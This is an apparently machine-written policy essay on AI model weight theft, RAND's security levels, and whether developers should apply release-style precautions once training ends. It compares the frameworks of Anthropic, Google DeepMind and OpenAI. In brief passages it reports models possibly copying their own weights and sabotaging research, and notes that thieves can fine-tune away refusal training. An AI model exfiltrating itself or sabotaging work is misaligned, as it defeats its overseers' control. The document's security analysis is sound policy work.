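# Weight theft and the case for precaution when AI training ends

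## Model weights, the end of training, and the security levels

Model weights are the learned numbers that make up a trained AI model. They are stored in files, and anyone with a copy of the files and enough computing power can run the model without the developer's help. Developers aim much of their safety work at release, when outsiders get to use a model. Weight theft, the unauthorised copying of the files by an outsider or an employee, can give others the model without a release.

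Suppose a company finishes a model, finds in testing that it would help an amateur build a biological weapon, and decides not to release it. Some weeks later a thief copies the files. The company has fully complied with a policy that covers only release, but a would-be weapon builder may get the model anyway. This case is hypothetical. Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026), who wrote the *International AI Safety Report* with advice from nominees of more than 30 countries and international organisations, knew of no confirmed, publicly documented theft of weights up to December 2025. The case still raises the questions of whether a developer should take the precautions of release as soon as the finished files exist, and how secure the files would have to be to make that unnecessary.

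### From pretraining to release

A large AI model is a neural network, which consists of layers of simple processing units joined by connections. Each connection has a strength, called its weight. During training, an algorithm runs examples through the network, measures the errors and adjusts the weights to reduce them. The model's abilities come from these adjusted weights rather than from instructions someone wrote, so a copy of the weights is nearly a copy of the model.

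Training has two main stages. Pretraining exposes the network to enormous amounts of text, images or other data, and takes weeks or months on tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips. It produces a "base model" with broad knowledge. Post-training refines the base model with further examples and with rewards for good answers. Developers also train the model to refuse harmful requests at this stage. Throughout both stages, they save copies of the current weights, called checkpoints, partly so that they don't lose the whole run if hardware fails.

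Training ends when a developer has completed pretraining and post-training and has a finished model that it could use or release. The developer partly decides when that is. According to Bengio and colleagues, developers alternate during post-training between refining a model and testing it until the results satisfy them, and they often continue to adjust it after release. A thief does not have to wait for a finished model, since a base model already contains most of what pretraining, the expensive stage, produced, and a capable thief could do some post-training.

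After training, a developer can deploy a model internally, release it, or do both. Internal deployment means that the company's own staff use the model, for instance to write code or run experiments. Release means letting outsiders use it, and it takes two forms. In a release through a controlled service, people send requests to the model over the internet and get answers back, while the weights stay on servers that the developer controls. The developer can put filters around the model, watch for misuse, ban a customer or switch the service off. In a release of the weights, the developer publishes the files for download. Users can then strip out the model's safety training and run it where nobody is watching, and the developer cannot recall the copies.

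| Stage | What happens | Copies of the weights |
|---|---|---|
| Pretraining | The network learns from a huge body of data | Checkpoints build up in the data centre while the run continues |
| Post-training | The developer refines and tests the base model | The base model, plus checkpoints from the rounds of refinement |
| End of training | The developer has a model it could use or release | The finished weights, usually with older checkpoints beside them |
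| Internal deployment | Staff use the model | Stored copies, plus running copies on company or rented servers |
| Release through a service | Outsiders send requests | The same, with more running copies to meet demand |
| Release of the weights | Anyone downloads the files | Copies anywhere, so stealing one is pointless |

*Securing AI Model Weights*, by the research organisation RAND (2024), named five settings in which developers have to protect weights: training, research on trained models, internal deployment, a public service, and installations where another organisation runs the model on its own machines. The first three arise even if the model is never released. In *Security*, a talk by the co-lead of a task force on protecting AI data centres, Thiergart (2025) mentioned that researchers sometimes still kept weights on their own hardware and laptops, though she expected the practice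 to fade.

Taking a model off a public service ends misuse through that service, and halting internal use ends misuse by staff, but copies of the model's files remain. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models for dangerous abilities, makes this point in a footnote to its January 2025 post *AI models can be dangerous before public deployment*. It concluded that training is much less reversible than internal use or public deployment. That is true if public deployment means release through a service, but not if it means release of the weights, which is the least reversible step of all. A developer could also undo training, in a sense, by deleting every checkpoint, but it would lose a model that, by Bengio and colleagues' estimate, now costs hundreds of millions of dollars to make.

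That cost is also why RAND singled out the weights as the thing to protect. Training GPT-4, then OpenAI's leading model, had reportedly cost $78 million, and a rival starting from scratch would also have needed the data and the expertise. Running such a model cost an estimated half a cent or less per thousand tokens, or about 750 words. RAND thought that, besides computing power, a thief would need only the model's architecture, meaning how its layers fit together, and might be able to work that out from the weights. Finding machines that can hold terabytes of weights makes running a stolen model somewhat harder than the per-token price suggests, but it is still far cheaper than training one.

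### Other ways to lose a model

Thieves and rivals can get at a model's abilities without touching the weights. One way is distillation, in which a "student" model is trained to imitate the outputs of a "teacher" and picks up some of its ability, sometimes from very little data. Bengio and colleagues cite researchers who fine-tuned highly capable models on as few as 1,000 examples from a leading one. RAND counts distillation among the ways of attacking weights, along with hacking and bribery. For the question of timing, it is better to treat distillation separately, because it requires a supply of the model's answers. A company can largely prevent outsiders from distilling a model by never releasing it, but that does much less to stop someone from copying the files.

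Thieves may also target training methods. *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, 2026), a RAND follow-up to the 2024 report, compares the theft of weights with the theft of the techniques behind them. Stolen weights give their new owner "immediate, deployable capability", while a stolen technique yields a model only once someone with chips, data and skilled engineers applies it. The technique can then improve every later model they build. Techniques are also much harder to guard, because an engineer can memorize one or reveal it in conversation, whereas the weights of a leading model fill terabytes of storage. A developer could therefore lose its methods even if its weights stay safe.

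A model might also copy its own weights off the developer's machines, but this danger is separate from theft and belongs to the study of how to control AI systems.

### What release sets in motion

The proposal to act at the end of training borrows from an older idea about uncertain risks. *The precautionary principle*, a summary on EUR-Lex, the European Union's official law portal, describes a principle for cases where scientific data do not allow a complete evaluation of a risk. In these cases, authorities may stop the distribution of a product that is likely to be hazardous or order it off the market. Similarly, a precautionary trigger is an event that obliges an AI developer to act against a serious risk before anyone has proven it.

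Many companies already handle release this way. Before releasing a model, a developer normally tests it for dangerous abilities and has people try to break its safeguards. The developer adds protections where the results call for them, such as more refusal training or filters that block harmful requests and answers, and then someone decides whether to release the model. Together, these steps are called "release-level precaution". Bengio and colleagues report that in 2025 several companies released new models with additional safeguards because testing could not rule out that the models would meaningfully help novices develop biological weapons. This was precaution in the strict sense, because the companies acted without proof that the models would give such help.

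Twelve companies published or updated documents in 2025 setting out how they would manage such risks. The documents typically consist of if-then commitments, in which the company will take stated measures if a model reaches a stated level of ability. Each commitment needs a condition, based on how dangerous the model is, and a deadline for the developer to check it. The dispute here is mostly about the deadline. METR found that many companies' policies, including those of OpenAI and Google DeepMind, concentrated on testing before public deployment. METR compared this to crash tests for cars and clinical trials for medical devices, which make sense when a product is mainly dangerous to the people who use it. It considered such testing probably necessary for AI too, but not sufficient.

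If the trigger moved to the end of training, a developer would run the same tests once the finished weights existed, even if it had no plans to release the model. It would then face a similar decision, but with no release to approve or refuse, it would have to decide whether it could safely keep the weights.

### The five security levels

The usual scale for describing who might try to steal model weights, and what it would take to stop them, comes from RAND's 2024 report. Its researchers interviewed 32 experts from government, the security industry, AI companies and elsewhere, and catalogued 38 kinds of attack. They sorted attacking operations by the people, time and money behind them into five classes, called operational capacities (OC1 to OC5). Each security level, SL1 to SL5, is the protection needed against the class with the same number.

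| Level | What the protection should achieve | The matching class of attacker |
|---|---|---|
| SL1 | Likely stops amateurs | OC1: one person with limited skill, several days, up to $1,000 |
| SL2 | Likely stops most opportunistic attacks by professionals | OC2: one capable professional, several weeks, up to $10,000 |
| SL3 | Likely stops criminal syndicates or insiders | OC3: ten experienced professionals, several months, up to $1 million; or an insider with fewer resources but real access |
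| SL4 | Likely stops most standard operations by leading state-level attackers | OC4: 100 specialists, a year, up to $10 million, with the backing of a state |
| SL5 | Could plausibly stop most top-priority operations by the most capable states | OC5: 1,000 specialists with skills years ahead of public knowledge, several years, up to $1 billion |

The steps between security levels are uneven. The attacker's budget rises a hundredfold between SL2 and SL3, and again between SL4 and SL5. The controls a developer needs grow from ordinary good practice to completely isolating stored weights from outside networks. RAND grouped disgruntled researchers and criminal gangs together in SL3, though they go about theft quite differently, because defending against either takes a comparable investment.

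The classes describe operations, so the same attacker can appear in several of them. A skilled hacking group counts as a weak attacker when it attacks targets at random. According to RAND, the leading states can each carry out more than 100 OC4 operations a year, but OC5 covers only the handful they care about most. A developer's risk of an OC5 attack therefore depends a good deal on how much some government wants that particular model, which the developer may not know.

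Company policies now use the scale as a benchmark. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025), which assesses such policies, quotes one developer's commitment to security "at a level generally aligned with RAND SL 2" and criticizes the phrase as vague. The assessment also identifies a weakness in the scale: RAND specifies the attacker's budget in dollars but doesn't give a probability for "likely", so two developers could both claim SL3 and mean quite different odds of losing their weights. The wording for SL5 is weaker still, requiring only that someone could plausibly claim the system would stop the attacks it covers.

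RAND also left others to decide which level a given model needs, including a model that could help build a weapon. The scale only matches protective measures to the attackers they should stop.

### Four positions

There are roughly four views on what a developer should do in the meantime. Some people think a finished model that could be stolen deserves the same precautions as a released one, starting when training ends. Others would keep release as the main checkpoint and put the extra effort into security to make theft unlikely. A third group thinks the end of training is already too late, and that the developer should decide before training starts whether it can safely hold the finished model. Still others doubt that such precautions are worthwhile, either because theft adds little to the risk from models that others will soon have anyway, or because holding back would do more harm than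 good.

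## The case for treating a trained model as if it were released

The case for starting precautions at the end of training rests on four premises:

1. Anyone who has the weights and enough computing power can use the model.
2. Outsiders or employees can steal the weights as soon as the files exist.
3. Nobody can undo the theft.
4. The developer's safeguards do not bind the thief.

The important decision therefore comes when the weights exist, because a developer may already have lost control of the model by the time it considers release.

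Having a model's weights is enough to use it, which follows from what weights are, and RAND's figures suggest that running a stolen model costs much less than training one. The premise about theft is deliberately limited to the claim that it is possible, leaving open how likely it is. RAND's 38 kinds of attack are enough to support that claim. After a theft, a developer can fix the vulnerability the thief used, but it cannot delete the thief's copy and may never learn that the copy exists.

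Filters and misuse monitoring run on the developer's servers, so they don't protect a stolen copy. Refusal training is part of the weights, but a thief can remove it with further training. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, sets out how it manages catastrophic risks in its *Responsible Scaling Policy*. In the first version (Anthropic, 2023), the company expected that refusal training "can almost certainly be fine-tuned away" for less than 1% of what the model cost to train. It therefore classified models by their "underlying knowledge and abilities", whether or not they would refuse a dangerous request.

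So a dangerous model can get out before anyone releases it. That alone doesn't show that the developer should take precautions, because theft might be very unlikely, or the drawbacks of the precautions might outweigh their benefits.

### METR's argument

METR's January 2025 post comes closest to making this case in full. METR named three dangers that a powerful model poses to the public before release: theft, misuse by employees, and the model pursuing unintended goals, for instance by sabotaging research or copying its own weights elsewhere. Misuse by employees and misbehaviour by the model arise mostly when someone is running it, although METR thought misbehaviour could also occur during training. Theft, however, remains a danger even when a finished model sits unused on a disk. METR wrote that "even storing a powerful AI's weights could pose an unacceptable security threat".

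METR's footnote on reversibility gives the reason for treating a trained model as if it were released, which is that a developer that stops training still has weights someone could steal. But METR says possession creates this risk only "absent strong security measures". Anyone who thinks such measures are achievable can accept the whole footnote and still keep release as the main checkpoint.

METR also compared AI to dangerous pathogens and nuclear technology, where society requires strong security long before deployment. The comparison seems right, but it supports requiring security more directly than requiring a procedure of testing and then deciding, like the one before a release.

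METR itself didn't quite recommend that precautions start when training ends. It wanted developers to forecast what a model will be able to do and avoid building one they can't handle, which means deciding before training. It also wanted them to secure their existing weights before developing more powerful models. For dangerous-capability tests, its minimum was a deadline before *widespread internal use*, which may begin some time after training ends.

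Anyone who wants precautions to start at the end of training therefore has to justify that choice. The best reason is probably that developers can then test the finished model for the first time. Anthropic's 2023 policy warned that a partly trained model may do worse in tests because its fine-tuning is incomplete. Forecasts of the finished model's abilities are even less reliable than those tests. The end of training is also the last point before internal use increases the number of running copies and the number of people with access to them.

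### How much evidence justifies a precaution

The argument needs a rule for acting under uncertainty, because the fact that a thief could take the model does not by itself show that the developer should act. Precautionary principles are meant to supply such a rule, but they vary widely in what they require.

The best-known version of the precautionary principle is in the Rio Declaration, from a 1992 United Nations conference. Under the declaration, as quoted in the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Precautionary Principles*, "lack of full scientific certainty" is no reason to postpone cost-effective measures where there are threats of serious or irreversible damage. In *The Paralyzing Principle*, the legal scholar Cass Sunstein (2002) called weak versions like this sensible but objected to strong ones because every option carries some risk, including regulation and doing nothing, so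 a principle that forbids risky actions forbids all of them.

The philosopher Daniel Steel has a way around this. According to a review of his book *Philosophy and the Precautionary Principle*, he builds a separate version of the principle for each setting from three parts: a harm condition (what kind of damage counts), a knowledge condition (how much evidence is needed) and a recommended precaution. The precaution must be proportional, which for Steel means consistent and efficient. It is consistent if the same version of the principle doesn't also recommend against it because of the harm it might do. Efficiency means choosing the cheaper of two precautions when both are consistent.

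For a trained model, the harm condition is a catastrophe that the model makes possible. The knowledge condition is harder to settle. One version of the principle, which *Is the Precautionary Principle Really Incoherent?* (2017) quotes, restricts any activity with a "scientifically plausible mechanism" leading to catastrophe. A laxer condition, which the review of Steel's book gives as an example, requires only that nobody has proven the technology harmless beyond a reasonable doubt.

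AI companies already use a standard near the lax end when they judge what a model can do. Under the second version of its policy, Anthropic (2024) had to show that a model was unlikely to reach a dangerous level of ability. If it couldn't, it would "act as though the model has surpassed the Capability Threshold". For theft, the middle standard seems enough, because each step has a plausible mechanism. Attackers know ways into company networks, and they can run stolen weights and remove the refusal training. Nobody can put a precise probability on the whole chain, because no theft of a leading model's weights has been confirmed. Precautionary principles are meant for cases like this. When precise predictions are available, an ordinary comparison of costs and benefits works better.

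Steel's consistency test rules out some responses to this evidence. Consider a rule that developers should delete any model for which there is a plausible path from theft to catastrophe. Deletion has plausible paths to catastrophe too, because the model might have helped find the software flaws that attackers later use, or a less careful company might take the lead. Such a low bar for evidence would therefore support both deleting the model and keeping it. Cutting the number of copies carries no comparable danger, so the same evidence can justify it. The greater a precaution's downsides, the stronger the evidence a developer should need before taking it.

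#### Why irreversibility counts

Irreversibility affects the value of waiting. In *Irreversible and Catastrophic* (2006), Sunstein argued that when a harm is irreversible and regulators don't know how large or likely it is, they should buy an "option" to prevent it later. In finance, the holder of an option pays a fee now for the right to make a trade in the future. The fee is worth paying if the holder may learn something in the meantime that changes their decision.

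The drawback of this precaution is delay. A developer that locks up its new weights for a month and then finds that the model is harmless has lost only a month. If it leaves the weights exposed and learns after a theft that the model can help build a weapon, it cannot undo the mistake.

The option is valuable only if the month produces information that could change the decision. If the tests are too weak for any result to reassure anyone, or if the developer would carry on whatever the results, the developer gains nothing from it. Irreversibility favours caution, but not when keeping the option open would mean giving up more than it is worth.

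*The Catastrophic Harm Precautionary Principle* (Sunstein, 2006) gives further reasons to guard against the worst case when a catastrophe is possible. People sometimes fail to appreciate the expected value of truly catastrophic losses. Political actors may also put off precautions without good reason when the costs come now and the benefits come much later. Sunstein was writing about governments, but a company with a finished model it could be selling has much the same incentive to delay.

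### Whether the argument proves too much

One objection is that the four premises fit almost any valuable secret, such as a finished film before its premiere. Anyone with the file can watch it, insiders can copy it, nobody can recall the copies, and pirates can ignore the studio's rules about who may see it. Yet nobody thinks a studio needs to make a special safety decision on the day the editing ends.

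Irreversibility alone doesn't distinguish the two cases. Sunstein (2010) pointed out in *Irreversibility* that any loss is irreversible in a sense, because time only runs one way. He identified two more useful meanings, the option value of staying flexible and the distinctive or even unique character of certain losses. A studio has some option value to protect, but the loss it faces is financial.

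So the argument also needs the premise that the model could plausibly help cause a catastrophe. Anthropic's 2023 policy defines a catastrophe as thousands of deaths, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage, that an AI model directly causes and that wouldn't have happened without it. This premise excluded real models. Anthropic wrote at the time that it did not believe "merely possessing today's models" posed a significant risk of catastrophe, and it put Claude 2 in the lower category.

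With the extra premise, the argument still covers some things besides AI, such as stocks of dangerous pathogens and designs for nuclear weapons. This doesn't count against it, since few people would want a laboratory to consider security only when it decides to send samples out. METR's comparison works well here.

But a laboratory usually knows which pathogen it is about to handle and can look up the precautions, while a developer doesn't know what its model can do until it tests it. Anthropic, which modelled its AI safety levels loosely on American biosafety levels, made the similar point that its higher levels covered systems nobody had yet built, whereas the highest biosafety levels cover existing pathogens. The trigger would therefore have to work in two steps. When training ended, the developer would test every model that might be near the threshold and give it some basic protection.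 Only models that the tests didn't show to be below the threshold would then get stricter protection.

How much the extra premise narrows the argument depends on what "plausibly" means. If it means that testing can't rule out a catastrophe, the premise would probably apply to nearly every model the few leading companies train, though it would have little effect on a small company with an ordinary model. Several leading models met that standard in 2025, when companies added safeguards because they couldn't rule out that the models would give novices meaningful help with biological weapons.

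### What the trigger would require

Only some release precautions apply to a model that has been trained but not released. The testing and the obligation to make a decision still apply, but filters, account bans and refusal training do nothing against someone who holds the model's files. Different protections have to replace them.

| Measure | Does it make theft harder? | Does it limit the harm after a theft? |
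|---|---|---|
| Dangerous-capability tests at once | No | Only by showing what to prepare for |
| Fewer copies | Yes | No |
| Restricted access | Yes, especially against insiders | No |
| Offline storage | Yes, a great deal | No |
| Notice to government | Perhaps, if agencies help with security | Yes, if they prepare |
| Early help for defenders | No, and it may add some exposure | Yes |
| Deletion | Yes, for copies nobody has yet taken | No |

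Before a release, a developer tests whether customers can get dangerous help despite the safeguards. To prepare for theft, it has to test a version without safeguards, because a thief will strip them out. Under its 2024 policy, Anthropic told its testers to assume that "jailbreaks and model weight theft are possibilities" (a jailbreak is a trick that gets a model to ignore its refusal training). They were to test models without their safety training and allow for the fine-tuning and tools a realistic attacker would have. Anthropic aimed to finish testing within about a month.

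A month is a long time to leave a possibly dangerous model without extra protection, so the less disruptive restrictions should start before the results come in. Developers can reduce the number of copies by removing the weights from research machines and deleting unneeded old checkpoints. They can also limit access to people whose jobs require the weights and prevent any employee from exporting them alone. Both measures slow researchers down, but the developer can still use the model.

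Offline storage is less practical because neither staff nor customers can use weights on a disconnected drive. The 2024 policy named a milder form as a stopgap, in which Anthropic would keep the weights on a "single-purpose, isolated network" until it could meet its normal security standard. That might allow testing but not general use. It suits a model whose owner is still deciding what to do with it, but is little help for one that thousands of employees rely on.

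Telling the government and helping defenders work differently, because they are ways to prepare for a theft that may happen anyway. Anthropic promised in 2024 to notify "a relevant U.S. Government entity" if a model needed more than the company's baseline protection. An agency could then watch for signs of theft or prepare for the kind of attack that the model makes easier. A developer whose model is good at finding software flaws can give defenders time by using it to find and report flaws before a thief can use it to look for them. Giving outsiders direct access to the model would create more running copies and more accounts to attack, so developers should probably provide some of the help by sharing findings instead. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) includes a plan of this type for models that could help create new biological or chemical weapons. The company will identify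 the most worrying routes to an attack and share recommendations for early detection and response with policymakers.

Deletion is the only measure that fully removes the risk of future theft, but it does nothing about a copy that has already been stolen. The developer also keeps its data and methods and could train the model again. Because retraining would cost so much, deletion is a very expensive way to delay the risk, and it belongs last among the options.

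### Anthropic's 2023 policy and its later versions

The closest thing to a precedent is Anthropic's policy of September 2023, which split the risks of a model into two classes. Deployment risks come from using the model. Containment risks "arise from merely possessing a powerful AI model", and the first example was a model that could enable weapons of mass destruction "if stolen and used by a malicious actor". Each safety level had separate measures for each class, with the containment measures listed under the heading "Required to store model weights". Storing the weights therefore created obligations even if nobody ever ran the model.

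Anthropic's third AI safety level, ASL-3, applied to models that would substantially increase the risk of catastrophic misuse or that showed early signs of acting autonomously. For these models, Anthropic committed to hardening its security until "non-state attackers are unlikely to be able to steal model weights" and states "cannot steal them without significant expense". That standard is probably close to SL3 on the scale RAND published the following year. It left open the possibility that a determined government would steal the weights.

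Anthropic also committed to "pause training before a model's capability level outstrips the Containment Measures". It planned to test a model every three months and each time its effective compute (computing power, adjusted for improvements in method) had grown fourfold. It aimed for the tests to give warning at one-sixth of the effective compute that worried it, so that training could safely continue during testing. If a model exceeded that level anyway, staff would "immediately lock down access to the weights", and senior executives would meet to decide whether the danger justified deleting them. Anthropic also promised to manage its finances so that it could afford a pause, or "an extended delay between training and deployment".

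The policy shares all the premises about theft and includes several of the measures in the table, but its timing is different. Anthropic wanted the security in place before it trained a dangerous model, and the lockdown was an emergency procedure in case that plan failed. Supporters of a trigger at the end of training can cite the policy for the idea that possessing a model is a risk, but it supports making the decision before training at least as well.

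The October 2024 version replaced "containment" with a security standard and spelled out what would happen if Anthropic had a model it couldn't protect. The company could "deploy or store a model" only if the model was well below the dangerous thresholds or the stronger safeguards were in place. Otherwise, it would use stopgaps such as the isolated network and pause the pretraining of any model at least as capable. If no stopgap was adequate, Anthropic wrote, "we will delete model weights". That is firmer than a meeting about deletion, although Anthropic added that such strong restrictions should rarely be necessary. The new version was looser in other places, such as allowing six months between full rounds of testing. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025) still presented the whole scheme as a commitment "not to train or deploy" models capable of catastrophic harm without adequate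 safeguards.

Anthropic gave up the unconditional form of that commitment in February 2026. It argued that the overall danger depends on every developer, and that if one paused while others pressed on with weak protections, the least careful developers would set the pace and the one that paused would lose its ability to do safety research. It now lists what it plans to do itself separately from what it thinks the whole industry should do. Under the industry list, a developer whose models could help create new biological weapons should make a strong argument that theft of the weights won't make a catastrophe significantly more likely. Anthropic thinks this would take security of roughly SL4. But it says of the industry recommendations that it "cannot commit to following them unilaterally", and it kept that sentence in the July 2026 version. For its own models, it promises to maintain or improve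 its ASL-3 protections.

The February version also changed what triggers an assessment. Anthropic must now publish regular risk reports covering its publicly deployed models, and its internally deployed ones if they pose significant extra risk. The 2023 version had a separate column for storage, but Anthropic may now leave a dangerous model out of its reports if the model is finished and in storage.

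### The waiting periods of November 2026

Anthropic has since adopted a rule that applies from the end of training. For the first 14 days after training a model that advances the frontier, the company will not use it for research aimed at making future models more capable. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, announced the rule in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), along with other measures, including a delay of at least six weeks to the pretraining of the company's next model.

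In the passage that Reece (2026) quoted in *Today's AI safety posts*, Amodei wanted the wait to prevent a new model from immediately starting to improve the next one and to give human researchers more time to study it, not to guard against theft. His critics judged the measure on the same terms. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, estimated that a 14-day wait would postpone the full automation of AI research by about two weeks if the company kept to it throughout a period of rapid AI progress. Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, thought 14 days hopelessly inadequate and noted that Amodei had proposed a legal minimum of 60 to 90 days.

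The wait would do little against a thief, because it forbids one use of the model and leaves the weights where they were. But it is a useful precedent for the timing, since it shows that a company can attach an obligation to the end of training and estimate what the delay will cost.

Amodei also disclosed that Anthropic had delayed the full internal deployment of a frontier model. *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security* (Johnson, 2026) reports that the company limited the model's use while it continued testing and strengthened its "monitoring and controls". This may have reduced the exposure of the weights a little, if fewer staff and machines had access to them, but Amodei did not say that this was a purpose of the delay. Delaying a model's release protects it no better against theft. *I take responsibility* (Constantin, 2026) reports that Anthropic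 held back its Mythos model for four months, and the weights could have been stolen at any point in that time.

Other parts of Amodei's essay did address theft. Deutscher (2026), in *Dario Amodei outlines AI policy suggestions, Anthropic's internal safety efforts*, reported that Amodei wanted auditors to use simulated cyberattacks to test how well companies protect their weights, and that Anthropic was replacing outside software with its own code to make its weights harder to steal. In a passage that Lifland quoted, Amodei also proposed a law requiring companies to assess risks, including threats to security, when they start training a new frontier model and again when they start using it internally. A company that finished a dangerous model but did not use it would only have to do the first assessment, before it knew what the model could do.

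## The case for better security with release as the main checkpoint

Someone can accept every premise about theft and still think the end of training is the wrong time for a release-style decision. On this view, theft is a failure of security, so developers should respond by improving it. Filters, account checks and staged access (opening a model to a few trusted customers before everyone else) don't restrict someone who has stolen the model. A developer that had to finish these measures before using a new model could lose weeks or months without making its files any harder to steal.

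Release safeguards are also hard to design before anyone has planned a release. Under OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025), the company's policy on severe risks, staff start from a proposed deployment, identify the ways it could lead to severe harm, and choose safeguards for each. Under Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026), reviewers can consider how widely the company will offer the model and whether a rival already offers something as dangerous with weaker safeguards. A developer that has just finished training may not know either of these things yet. It could choose safeguards provisionally, but would probably have to repeat much of the work before release.

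Release is also when the number of users jumps. Anthropic relied on this in May 2025, when it dropped the requirement that its ASL-3 security stop sophisticated insiders and insiders compromised by a state. It was worried about large numbers of people getting an unguarded model that could help them make weapons, and it thought a universal jailbreak, one that works on all kinds of requests, was more likely than theft to cause this. The argument works well for weapons that become a serious danger when many amateurs try to make them. It is weaker where one capable team would be enough, and it assumes that a thief keeps the files instead of posting them online.

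### Security measures and deployment measures

Google DeepMind separates security mitigations, which aim to stop people from copying or altering the weights without permission, from deployment mitigations, which aim to stop misuse of a model that is in service. Anthropic made the same distinction in its October 2024 plans for ASL-3, and the two lists of measures have little in common. For deployment, it planned tiers of access, filters that check requests and answers as they arrive, slower monitoring afterwards, and a procedure for patching new jailbreaks. For security, it planned to require approval from several people for access to the weights, grant that access only temporarily, allow only approved software on staff computers, plant fake weights as bait for intruders, and sweep its offices for listening devices.

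Google DeepMind and OpenAI both require security measures earlier than misuse safeguards. If a Google DeepMind model reaches a critical level of ability in weapons, cyberattacks or manipulation, the company requires adequate security before developing it further, but requires misuse safeguards only for external deployment. OpenAI likewise requires security controls during development and misuse safeguards before external deployment. METR's complaint that company policies concentrate on the period just before public deployment therefore doesn't apply to these two companies' security rules, at least on paper.

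The complaint still applies to their testing. Google DeepMind commits to a full assessment of dangerous abilities only before a new frontier model's first external deployment, although it also runs checks during development "as appropriate". OpenAI tests the frontier models it plans to release and any internal agent that substantially advances what AI can do. It will also test a model partway through development if it forecasts that the model could pose a severe risk before release.

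The security a model needs depends on what the model can do, so a developer that keeps a new model in-house and fully tests it only months later may find that it has been guarding the files too lightly all along. Supporters of better security therefore also need a test at or near the end of training, even if they can do without the rest of the release procedure. The remaining disagreement is about what happens after the test. Supporters of the earlier trigger want a formal decision about whether the developer can safely keep the model, while supporters of better security want the developer to apply whatever protection the test shows is necessary and carry on.

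One kind of misuse safeguard, keeping dangerous knowledge out of the model, still protects a stolen copy. OpenAI's examples include filtering dangerous material out of the training data and "unlearning", or erasing particular knowledge from a model. A thief would then have to find the missing material and train the model on it. But developers have to filter data before the model learns from it, so this exception favours deciding even earlier.

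### Anthropic's table

Version 3.4 of Anthropic's policy took effect in July 2026, and Anthropic still listed it as the current version on 2 December. Its main table has three columns: thresholds of ability or use, the company's own plans, and its recommendations for the industry. RAND's levels appear only in the third column, so "SL4" there is a recommendation to the industry, not a promise by Anthropic.

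The first row covers models that could significantly help people with basic technical training, such as a science degree, to make and use known kinds of chemical or biological weapons. Anthropic recommends that developers make a strong argument that neither the use of their products nor the theft of their weights will make individuals and fairly small teams significantly more likely to cause a catastrophe. It expects the argument about theft to require precautions such as central control over outside applications and software updates, to protect against *opportunistic* attempts. Anthropic itself plans to maintain or improve its ASL-3 protections. It expects these to meet the industry recommendation continuously, but does not guarantee this.

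The second row concerns novel weapons, with consequences comparable to COVID-19 or worse. A model crosses this threshold if it could replace one of the few hundred leading specialists that a team with millions of dollars and recently qualified scientists would otherwise need to recruit. The industry recommendation rises to roughly SL4 because it covers well-resourced attackers. The company plan stays at ASL-3 or better, applied to a wider range of uses. The two columns therefore differ most in practice for the weapons that could do the most damage.

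The third row is about AI systems that could sabotage the work of companies or governments that rely on them. It doesn't mention theft. Its measures, such as restricting and monitoring what the AI does, are for a running model.

Theft matters again in the fourth row, where the threshold is either a model that could replace all of Anthropic's research scientists and engineers at no more than five times the cost, or a doubling of the pace of AI progress that plausibly comes from automation. The industry recommendation is again roughly SL4, but the attackers now include teams backed by the most powerful states. SL4 is not meant to stop those states' top-priority operations, and a model that can automate AI research seems like a target they would give top priority. SL4 may therefore be too low to support the argument Anthropic wants developers to make. The recommendation also covers malicious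 employees with the highest level of access, including the chief executive. Anthropic had excluded sophisticated insiders from its ASL-3 standard a year earlier, reasoning that a few thieves hardly changed the risk from amateur weapon builders.

Anthropic's own plan for this row includes "moonshot" research projects, launched by April 2026, that seek unprecedented levels of security against the best-resourced attackers. It also plans to log all critical AI development work and use AI to search the logs for security threats and suspicious behaviour by staff. Another item, finding jailbreaks better than the outside participants in its bug bounties do, helps with a release but doesn't protect against theft. According to Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates*, the company completed that item in October 2026.

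In both SL4 rows, the security level depends on politics as well as the model. Anthropic recommends calibrating security to the strongest plausible attackers who are not bound by a credible safety regime. If two countries enforced such a regime on their developers, those developers would not have to guard against theft by each other, and the level could fall.

The right column can become binding in some circumstances. If Anthropic has or will soon have a model that crosses the automated-research threshold, and has clear evidence that no competitor will have one soon, it commits to delaying development and deployment until it can make the strong argument. If all the competitors with such models can make that argument, it commits to matching them and to delaying until it does. Neither commitment covers a model that crosses only the novel-weapons threshold, or the most likely situation, a close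 race in which some competitors are careless. Anthropic says it would strongly consider a pause in other cases, but its objection to acting alone applies in those cases.

### How Google DeepMind and OpenAI match security to ability

Google DeepMind's framework is the easiest to compare with RAND's scale because it recommends a security level for each dangerous ability. Version 3.1, from April 2026, raised the level for weapons, cyberattacks and manipulation to Security Level 2+ (SL2+). Rijo (2026) reported in *Google raises security to level 2+ for 3 types of dangerous AI capability* that this was still the newest version in September. SL2+ starts from RAND's SL2 and adds protection against insiders and well-resourced attackers who don't work for a state, for instance through background checks and a team that hunts for intruders around the clock. Google DeepMind has adopted the goals of RAND's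 levels but not RAND's lists of concrete measures.

Google DeepMind gives a reason for each level. For weapons, it argues that the people who would gain most from the model have low to medium resources and are unlikely to be able to mount even an OC3-class attack. That is reasonable if the thief and the weapon builder are the same person, but a more skilled group could steal the weights and sell them. For cyberattacks, it concedes that well-resourced states might want the model, but still stops at SL2+ because it expects automated defences and social adaptation to limit the damage and thinks higher security would slow innovation too much. A model that has substantially accelerated AI progress gets SL3, and one that can fully automate the work of any of Google's AI research teams gets SL4. Google DeepMind adds that the whole field would have to adopt SL4 at that point, and Anthropic says much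 the same.

OpenAI's framework dates from April 2025, and OpenAI (2026) described it in May as still the foundation of its approach to the most serious risks. It has two thresholds, High and Critical, and gives no RAND level for either. At High, OpenAI requires controls such as layered defences, strictly limited access, continuous monitoring and independent audits, and aligns them with general security standards like ISO 27001. A model that is High only in its ability to speed up AI research needs these controls but no misuse safeguards, so OpenAI treats that risk purely as a security matter. At Critical, OpenAI must halt further development until it has specified adequate safeguards and security controls. *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, an outside commentary, pointed out that the company had not yet specified them.

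| | Anthropic's recommendation to the industry | Google DeepMind | OpenAI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Helps people with basic training make known biological or chemical weapons | Precautions against opportunistic theft | SL2+ | High controls |
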